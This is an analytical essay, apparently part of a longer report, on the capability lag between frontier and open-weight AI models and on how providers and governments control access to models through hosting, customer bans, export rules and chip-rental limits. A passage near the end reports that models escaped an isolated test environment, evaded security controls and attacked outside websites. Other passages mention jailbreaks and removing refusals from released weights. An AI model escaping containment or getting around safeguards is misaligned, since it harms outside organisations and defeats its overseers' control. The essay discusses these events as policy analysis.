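Efficiency gains alone can't explain a lag of a few months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 11 times fewer. If efficiency improves threefold a year, Moonshot should have needed about 2.2 years to match GPT-5's performance with that much computation. It released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and the model scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0.

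Epoch AI labels the figure for GPT-5 speculative, and public benchmarks may overstate Kimi's abilities, but the difference would remain unless the estimate is several times too high. Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that followers get better training methods at the same time as leaders and use only models they train themselves. In practice, followers can also learn from published work which approach succeeds, and they can train their own models on the answers of a leader's model. Meta, by comparison, took 23 months to match GPT-3.

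A lag that depends on copying can grow if copying gets harder. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips in other Asian countries to Chinese companies, and Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it had fewer chips. American companies had also strengthened their defences against distillation. A few weeks later, Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro as only three months behind. The nine-month figure was a forecast, and the two figures may rest on different tests, so it's too early to say which is the better guide to 2027.

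### Does openness speed up the frontier?

A short lag shows that followers improve quickly, but not how fast the leaders advance. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the sharing of methods to speed up AI development and to benefit most people in the short run. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so when a laboratory publishes a method, others can apply it immediately without spending time rediscovering it. They may also improve it, and the laboratory can then use their improvements.

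Bostrom was concerned about what would happen as developers came close to very powerful AI. A laboratory that is two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be first. If everyone shares code and results, the leader may be only two months ahead and would lose its lead by spending the same six months on safety. The laboratory most willing to skip precautions then has a better chance of winning. He thought that sharing safety techniques had a better balance of good and bad effects than sharing code or capabilities.

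Others argue that fast copying slows progress at the frontier by making new frontier models a bad investment. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model, which then earns $200 million a month after running costs until followers match it, and nothing after that. If followers take eight months, the company earns $1.6 billion and makes a $600 million profit. If they take four months, it earns $800 million and loses $200 million, so it would do better not to train the model.

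The argument is weaker if some customers stay. If the model still earned $50 million a month for a year after followers caught up, the company would make $1.4 billion in total, even with the four-month lag. The company could also respond to fast copying by releasing its next model sooner. A shorter lag could therefore discourage or encourage investment, depending on how closely followers' models can replace the leader's and how much the leader can gain by staying ahead.

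### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The leaders' revenue grew enormously while the lag was short. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. CAISI reports that Zhipu earned $105 million in all of 2025. Anthropic's figure is about 600 times as large, though the two periods differ. Customers were evidently willing to pay a lot for a model that was a few months ahead.

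This doesn't refute the incentive argument, because until 2026 the open-weight models may not have been good substitutes. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 could hardly do the long coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of those tasks. @IT puts Kimi K3's cost at about half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and a third that of Fable 5.

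When Cloutier and colleagues published their analysis, Kimi K3 had been out for five weeks, so Anthropic's revenue could barely reflect the competition. They describe investors' fear that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and ruin the leaders' profit margins. Fireworks, the host that Cursor used for Composer 2, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, which is one sign that usage was moving to open models. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, although the two figures are from different dates and tokens from a cheap model bring in much less money.

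There is also no sign that leading companies cut their spending on training up to 2025. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million, according to Pilz and colleagues. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 took three times as much computation as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 24 times as much. Companies may have kept investing because they expected larger rewards later, in which case current profits would have had little effect on their decisions.

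Release dates give some support to the idea that competition makes leading developers hurry. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with three main versions in between, an average of one every 65 days. Anthropic released its Claude Opus models from 4 to 4.7 an average of 82 days apart. An open-weight model takes four months to match one of these models, and by then the original developer has usually replaced it.

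But more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can divide a year's progress into two launches or six. GPT-5.1 scores slightly below GPT-5 on the Epoch index, and the four releases after GPT-5 together added about 8 points in eight and a half months. Frequent launches bring each improvement to customers sooner, which matters if the company has only a few months to charge extra for it. They also leave less time for testing between versions, which fits Bostrom's argument, but we can't tell from release dates alone whether competition from followers was the cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and would even if nobody published any weights.

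The incentive argument is better supported for companies that publish their models. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that open-weight models are expensive to develop and that their developers often lack a clear way to earn the money back. As with open code, some developers can earn it back by selling chips or cloud services. Google and Meta can also draw on advertising profits, according to RedMonk's analysis in @IT. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no such business, though the Chinese government supports both.

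Several of these companies have become less open. Meta went from the open-weight Llama to the closed Muse Spark. Moonshot set stricter licence terms for Kimi K3 than for K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model while leaving a small version free. RedMonk suggests that the unclear economics may be one reason for this. A developer that publishes its weights has no lag to protect it, because other hosts can offer the same model almost at once. Fast copying may therefore reduce the supply of open-weight models before it reduces investment at the frontier.

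Even so, investors don't seem to require an immediate return. Zhipu gives away the weights of its leading models, yet its value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion by July, according to CAISI.

### Research done by AI inside closed laboratories

Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that leaders could pull away if their best models speed up their own research. A company with a better model and more chips can run more and better automated researchers, which may find more efficient training methods that the company keeps to itself. Followers would then miss out on part of the improvement that the paper's model assumes everyone shares.

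Suppose followers' efficiency improves threefold a year and a leader's improves fourfold because its internal models help. After two years, the leader gets 16 times as much out of each dollar as it did at the start, and the followers get 9 times as much. The leader would have an advantage of 1.8 to 1 even with equal budgets, and the followers would need about six more months to reach the efficiency the leader had at the two-year mark.

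The public evidence covers a much smaller case, the optimizer speedrun, in which Prime Intellect's agents beat the human record but relied on people for new ideas. Followers can also use capable agents by renting a leader's model or downloading one that is a few months older. The leader's private advantage therefore comes from the gap between its internal model and the tools available to everyone else, and that gap is worth less than the total benefit of automation.

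If automated research were already giving closed laboratories a large private advantage, the lag should be growing. Epoch AI's average did rise from three months to four, and the cyber results since April 2026 also suggest a growing lag, but Raschka's 93 days doesn't fit the pattern. Chip shortages and defences against distillation would also lengthen the lag, so the lag alone can't show the cause. A company could provide better evidence by reporting how much computation it needs to reach a fixed score with its current methods and with those it used a year earlier, and how many of the improvements came from its models.

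### Forecasting leaders, followers and the lag

A forecast that treats "AI progress" as one curve can't represent any of this. It is better to start with a curve *F*(*t*) for the best capability that any developer has at time *t*, and to write the followers' capability as

$$O(t) = F(t - L)$$

where *L* is the lag. The forecaster can then change the leaders' speed and the lag separately.

Followers improve faster than leaders only while the lag between them is shrinking. Suppose the frontier rises by one index point a month, and over one year the lag shrinks from eight months to four. The leaders gain 12 points that year and the followers gain 16, with the four extra points coming from the shorter lag. Once the lag settles at four months, the followers gain 12 points a year, the same as the leaders, and stay 4 points behind. A common mistake is to extend both trends from the first year and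 predict that the followers will draw level after another year. To overtake the leaders, the followers would have to stop relying on copying and find improvements of their own, and predicting that they will do so requires a separate assumption.

*L* should be a range that depends on the question. For general ability in published weights, three to nine months covers the estimates from 2026. For long cyberattacks, the evidence favours the upper part of that range. For a group that has to train its own model on a small budget, the cost formula above gives years. A forecaster who wants to know when a capability first exists should also add the leaders' delay before release, which outsiders know little about.

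An average of the gaps that have closed leaves out leads that are still open, including the longest ones. In July 2026, researchers could say that GLM-5.2 had taken four months to match Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but they couldn't know how long Mythos Preview would keep its lead. A forecaster should record an open gap as "at least three months so far", much as a medical study records survival times for patients who are still alive when it ends.

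Finally, the model should let the lag affect the leaders. Shared methods would raise the slope of *F*, and lost profits would lower it by reducing investment. The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger, so a careful forecaster would try both a positive and a negative net effect. Someone who expects tighter chip rules to hold back Chinese developers should lengthen *L* first. They should change *F* only if they also have a view on how much American companies gain from methods like DeepSeek's, and on what those companies would do with a longer lead.

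## Control while the model stays on a server

A lead of a few months is worth more if the leading developer can also decide who uses its model during that time. A company can do this while it hosts the model, because every request passes through its own computers, but it loses this control once it publishes the weights.

### What a provider can do

A request to a hosted model arrives with a key, a secret string of characters that links it to a customer's account. The provider can look up who opened the account, who pays for it and what requests it has sent before. Filters can check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer. The provider can also keep logs and search them for patterns across many accounts, which is how providers look for distillation.

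These checks let a provider offer different capabilities to different customers. For example, it can help everyone with ordinary programming but help only vetted customers with hacking. If the model has a fault, the provider can fix it for everyone at the same time. OpenAI removed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about a day.

A provider can also withdraw a model. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models in its API on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers had fine-tuned were to stop working the same day. Google planned to redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer models starting on 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' software would keep working, but the answers and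 the cost would change. These are routine retirements, but a provider can use the same controls to withdraw a dangerous model or cut off an unwelcome customer.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers should use these powers to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. AI software is information that a developer can share or keep secret, but Shevlane pointed out that it is also a tool people can use without having a copy. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model's safe abilities and withholds the dangerous ones.

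For structured access to work, the developer must restrict what people can do with the model and stop them from getting around those restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. That is very hard if the software runs on the user's own machine, so Shevlane thought cloud services were the best way to provide structured access. He also thought the services and the institutions around them needed much more development.

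The argument assumes that a provider can identify its customers and tell dangerous requests from safe ones. It also assumes that whoever controls access to the model will use that control well. Several events since September 2025 have tested these assumptions.

### Barring companies by their owners

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to organisations controlled by companies from an unsupported region, wherever those organisations operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any organisation that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly.

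Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence agencies, whatever their employees would prefer. It also worried that these companies would use Claude to improve their own models, including through distillation.

The new rule makes it harder to identify customers. If a company in Singapore applies for an account, Anthropic can no longer rely on its address and has to find out who owns the company, including the owners of any parent company. The 50% threshold is simple to apply, but a company with 49% Chinese ownership falls below it, and Anthropic then has to judge whether the minority owner controls the company. These checks don't help if the customer lies about who they are.

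The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, listed Alibaba among the companies that the ban could affect. Anthropic later said that Alibaba was still using Claude on a huge scale in mid-2026. If so, the ban failed to keep out one of the companies it most obviously covered. It may have done more to prevent ordinary commercial use, since building a product on accounts that Anthropic could close is risky for a Chinese company. But Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly took that risk when they passed customers' requests to Claude.

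### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had announced only days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

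A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued an export control directive. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known time the United States has used export controls against a particular frontier model. Under these controls, letting a foreign colleague use restricted technology can count as an export even if both work in the same American office.

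The order covered only foreign users, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone, presumably because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. It could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but requests don't include the user's nationality, and a single API key may serve a company's whole staff or a program that sends requests automatically.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company said it had received only verbal evidence, which concerned asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

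If that description is right, the example shows how hard it is to tell safe requests from dangerous ones. A programmer repairing her own software may send the same request as an attacker looking for its weaknesses. To avoid helping some attackers, a provider would have to refuse both and lose a useful product. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

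Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a similar criticism. The order followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump had told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Anthropic had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. Without published evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was also retaliation.

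The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic later released Fable 5.1. The suspension supports the technical half of Shevlane's case, because Anthropic could recall a model that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is much less encouraging about the institutions, because one letter with little explanation was enough to cause the recall.

### Cyber abilities for selected users

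Structured access works more as Shevlane intended when a provider restricts one ability and leaves the rest of the model available. Anthropic at first withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking skills. It gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing, and later announced that it would add about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

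Anthropic offered the next generation as one underlying model in two forms. The general public got Fable 5, which had safeguards, and a smaller group got Mythos 5, which had some of them removed. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra, refusing advanced cyber requests in the public version but giving members of the Daybreak programme more help.

These restrictions give defenders time to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally good model. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as the 2026 tests suggest, defenders have about that long. An organisation that gets access in the fifth month has little or none of that time left.

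Someone therefore has to decide who counts as a defender. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raised this problem for academic researchers, since access programmes could entrench existing inequalities. It recommended standard procedures for granting access, possibly set by the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data. The companies still choose the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. A large bank is easier to vet than a volunteer who maintains free software, even if the bank depends on that software.

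### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with its customer Cursor was about Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones, including Astra.

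The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that Musk had conceded that xAI trained its own models on OpenAI's output.

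Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that he had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, developers could also have kept using the models in Cursor with their own OpenAI keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. This made the cut-off less harmful but also a weaker protection, because the models' answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned.

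OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November, it extended that access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month, and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Grok Build will keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra. In return, OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX uses the models and their outputs.

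The companies have not disclosed the price and have said almost nothing about the protections. Clubic relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before it went public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI, but neither is confirmed. Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether the new protections solve the problem that OpenAI described in August. If they do, OpenAI got better terms by threatening to withdraw; if they don't, it gave its newest models to a customer it had called untrustworthy three months earlier.

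### Checks by companies that rent out chips

A developer that loses access to someone else's model can try to train its own, but that takes a lot of chips, which many developers rent. The companies that rent out the chips can see who is using enough computing power to train a model, though they don't control any particular model.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers help governments oversee the development of frontier AI. The providers would secure their data centres, keep records, verify who their customers are and what kind of work they do, and cut off customers who break the rules.

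Identity checks would work much as they do at banks. To estimate the size of a customer's project, a provider can calculate

$$C = n \cdot t \cdot p \cdot u$$

where *C* is the number of computing operations, *n* is the number of chips, *t* is the time in seconds, *p* is the most operations a chip can do per second, and *u* is the share of that maximum it achieves. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a customer rents 5,000 of them for 60 days and uses 40% of their capacity, the total is about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, almost twice Epoch AI's estimate for training Kimi K2.5.

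The provider already knows *n* and *t* because it bills for them, and *p* is in the chip's specifications, so it can make this estimate without reading the customer's code or data. Telling whether the customer is training a model or running one is harder, since a popular chatbot could also occupy 5,000 chips for two months. During pre-training, the chips exchange large amounts of data in a regular rhythm, while a chatbot's load rises and falls over the day with its users' activity. This difference is less clear during reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time writing answers, as it does when serving users.

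A developer can also split its work between several compute providers, so that each sees only part of the total. A government could add up the providers' reports, but it would then have a list of who is training what, and developers would reasonably want to know who else could see that list.

### US rules on rented chips

Until recently, US export controls covered selling advanced chips to Chinese companies much more clearly than renting chips to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had advised that they didn't apply to providing computing power as a service, because the provider didn't send the user any hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy.

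The Singapore-based company Megaspeed provides this kind of service to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). It is also suspected of illegally diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of advanced models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it warned that training models in the cloud for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited military use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026)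 made some direct sales easier by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions for certain chips going to China and Macau.

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that covers rental directly. It took effect three days later and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

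The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750.

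The table shows how long 750 H100s would take to do three jobs. The DeepSeek figure is based on the assumption that its H800 chips are as fast as H100s. The figures for the other two models are based on Epoch AI's estimates and the assumption that the chips reach 40% of their capacity.

| Job | Amount of computing | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 | About 142,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
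| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 7 months |
| Training GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 7 years |

The limit therefore makes it hard to train a large model from scratch on rented chips, but not to improve an existing one. DeepSeek used only 512 chips at a time for R1's reinforcement learning, which would have been under the limit. A Chinese developer could also pre-train a model on its own chips and rent American ones for the later stages. But post-training runs have grown since R1, so the limit will restrict some of them too.

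A company might try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several data centres. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, so this shouldn't work for a single training run spread across them. It might work for separate projects in unconnected data centres.

The rule requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres whether companies from the restricted countries own or control any of their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, which makes it harder for that company to evade the rule through an intermediary.

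According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres that already provide this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A data centre that takes on such a customer later also needs a licence, even if it installed the chips earlier. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this shipping requirement if they file monthly reports.

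These checks resemble those Heim and colleagues proposed, but they focus more on who owns the customer and how many chips it rents than on what it does with them. Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, are exempt as long as the company reports that it is using the exemption. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that such systems rely on people's past purchases and searches. The exemption raises the same problem of classifying workloads, because a data centre may find it hard to verify that chips rented for a recommender system aren't training a language model.

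The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Congress hadn't passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

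### Who else can use the switch

Anyone who can cut off a hacker's access to a hosted model can also cut off a competitor's or a critic's. A customer who depends on the model has to trust the company that runs it, the cloud company that supplies the chips, and the governments that can give those companies orders.

AI companies have already refused service to competitors. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cut off Cursor, because it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC (2026), a market research firm, wrote that the decision turned model access into "a competitive instrument".

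Cloud companies influence the AI companies in turn. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars, and the AI companies had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services. The investors also got a share of revenue or profits, certain rights to be consulted, and access to sensitive technical and business information.

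The FTC staff warned that these terms could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers, and for other companies to get computing power and engineers. This was a study, so it didn't decide whether anyone had broken the law. Britain's competition authority recommended in July 2025 that regulators investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses need special rules, and the European Commission opened investigations of both that November.

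The partnerships have since become less exclusive in some ways. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that their agreements had always allowed for partnerships like OpenAI's new one with Amazon (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can therefore get computing power from other companies, but Microsoft keeps its exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property.

Some of these companies are now customers, suppliers and competitors of one another. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. SpaceX also develops Grok, a competitor to Claude, and offers Claude in Grok Build. Each could hurt the other by ending a contract, which may discourage both from doing so. A start-up that only buys answers from Claude has no such leverage.

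OpenAI and Anthropic defend their decisions by pointing to the terms their customers agreed to. A provider that had to serve everyone couldn't enforce rules against hacking or unauthorised distillation. OpenAI said that it gave Cursor the longest notice its contract allowed and cared about keeping its models widely available. Anthropic believes that responsible companies should act to keep authoritarian governments from benefiting from their models. Customers can also switch to other providers. Cursor's figure of 5% suggests that most of its users would hardly have noticed the loss of OpenAI's models.

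This reply is fairly convincing when several companies offer models of similar quality. It is weaker for the most advanced cyber abilities, which only one or two companies may have, and it doesn't apply when a government orders a cut-off. The Fable 5 directive cut off foreign customers in allied countries along with everyone else, and China has proposed restrictions on exporting its own leading models. A foreign company that fears a sudden cut-off has good reason to choose an open-weight model, even if it performs slightly worse.

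Providers could reduce the risk of abusing their power to cut off customers by publishing their grounds for doing so, giving reasons for each decision and letting customers appeal to someone outside the sales department. Publishing a list of what SpaceX promised in December, for instance, would show other companies what OpenAI expects of them and make it easier to notice if OpenAI later treated a smaller competitor more harshly.

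### How hosted control fails

A provider can only apply its rules based on who it thinks the customer is. Someone who steals a company's API key also benefits from that company's good reputation, so the provider has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed. People can also create false accounts or buy access from resellers, as several Chinese companies allegedly did with Claude. Stricter identity checks help against false accounts, but much less against keys stolen from vetted customers.

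Distillation resembles the reverse engineering that Shevlane wanted developers to prevent, and it requires only ordinary use of the model. Providers can't take back copied answers, so governments may try to deter the companies that collect them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July 2026 that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, The Straits Times reported.

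If the weights leaked, the provider would lose the control that hosting gives it over the model. A thief copying an 800-gigabyte model at 100 megabytes per second would need a little over two hours. If the provider limited all outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing it. Customers would still get their answers, since text takes up very little space. But an employee who could change the limit could also help the thief, so the provider would have to restrict who can change it.

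Hosting a model doesn't protect against the provider's own mistakes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, as Ding and Anderson recount in Bloomberg. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Customer checks and account bans couldn't have stopped this, because no customer was involved. Structured access limits what outsiders can do with a model, but the developer's staff test it before those limits are in place and sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what it can do.

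## Control after code and weights are public

A developer can decide what to publish and when, but once it publishes a model's weights, it can no longer check requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Governments and companies can still put pressure on download sites and on businesses that host the model, or limit the supply of chips, but they can't get back the copies people have already downloaded.

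### Why a release can't be undone

Suppose 10,000 people download a model and the developer later asks them all to delete it. If 99.9% of them do, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it again. A site such as Hugging Face can remove the original and block identical files by comparing their digital fingerprints. But this check misses compressed or fully retrained copies, because their fingerprints differ from the original's.

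Someone who runs a model on their own computer sends the developer no requests, so the developer can't see what they do with it or switch them to a new version. If OpenAI had published the weights of the sycophantic GPT-4o, it could have offered a corrected version, and most people would probably have switched, but anyone who preferred the faulty one could have kept it. Similarly, a programmer can fix a security flaw in a published library within hours, but the old version still runs wherever nobody installs the fix.

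Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can usually remove those refusals with a little further training. A company deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to consider what the model can do once the refusals are removed.

### What developers and governments can still do

Tests before release are most useful if the testers have as much freedom as an attacker would. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking, then measured its abilities. Even a test like this can miss something, and if someone finds a better way to use the model a year later, the developer can't add a safeguard to the copies people already have.

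Delaying the release of a model's weights gives other people time to prepare. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, according to Ding and Anderson. A company can also offer a model as a service first and watch how people try to misuse it. Moonshot planned an 11-day gap between the launch of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights. That may be long enough to notice an obvious fault, but many organisations need longer to install a security update.

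A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill, for instance by leaving working attack code out of its training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the skill, which takes more work than removing a refusal. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk. Hacking skills are especially hard to keep out of a model because they overlap so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a software flaw already has much of the skill needed to exploit it.

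After release, licences mainly restrain companies that have something to lose in a lawsuit. Moonshot could sue a cloud host for breaking Kimi K3's terms, but the threat of a lawsuit won't deter an anonymous criminal. Download sites can ask people to identify themselves or can take a model down, which makes casual misuse less convenient.

Chip controls affect training much more than the use of a finished model. Under the new American rule, a Chinese company can still rent roughly 750 H100 chips in one place, enough to run more than 90 copies of Kimi K2.5 at four bits per weight.

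### China's draft export controls

China's government has proposed acting earlier, before a company sends a model abroad. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

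The proposed bans cover AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain performance thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents for use in such systems, and they cover models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the technologies that would need a licence, including AI that helps find software flaws, some agent technology, AI chip designs and methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips.

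Another item on the restricted list covers the core technology of large models. This includes weights, source code, architecture, methods for faster training and important checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A company would need a licence to export this technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
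- The model ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size limit as applying to models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. Both law firms, however, treat the data rule as a separate item. On their reading, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence whatever its training data, and the data rule could apply to a much smaller model. The data rule has an exception for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. If officials measure this in tokens, that would be 33 billion of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The developer must also take security precautions, make sure that the model doesn't reproduce the data, and show that the data hasn't substantially improved the ability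 to develop core technology in its field.

The size limit currently matters more than the computing limit. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

$$C = 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of China's limit. If it used every parameter for every token, the total would be about 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than three times the limit.

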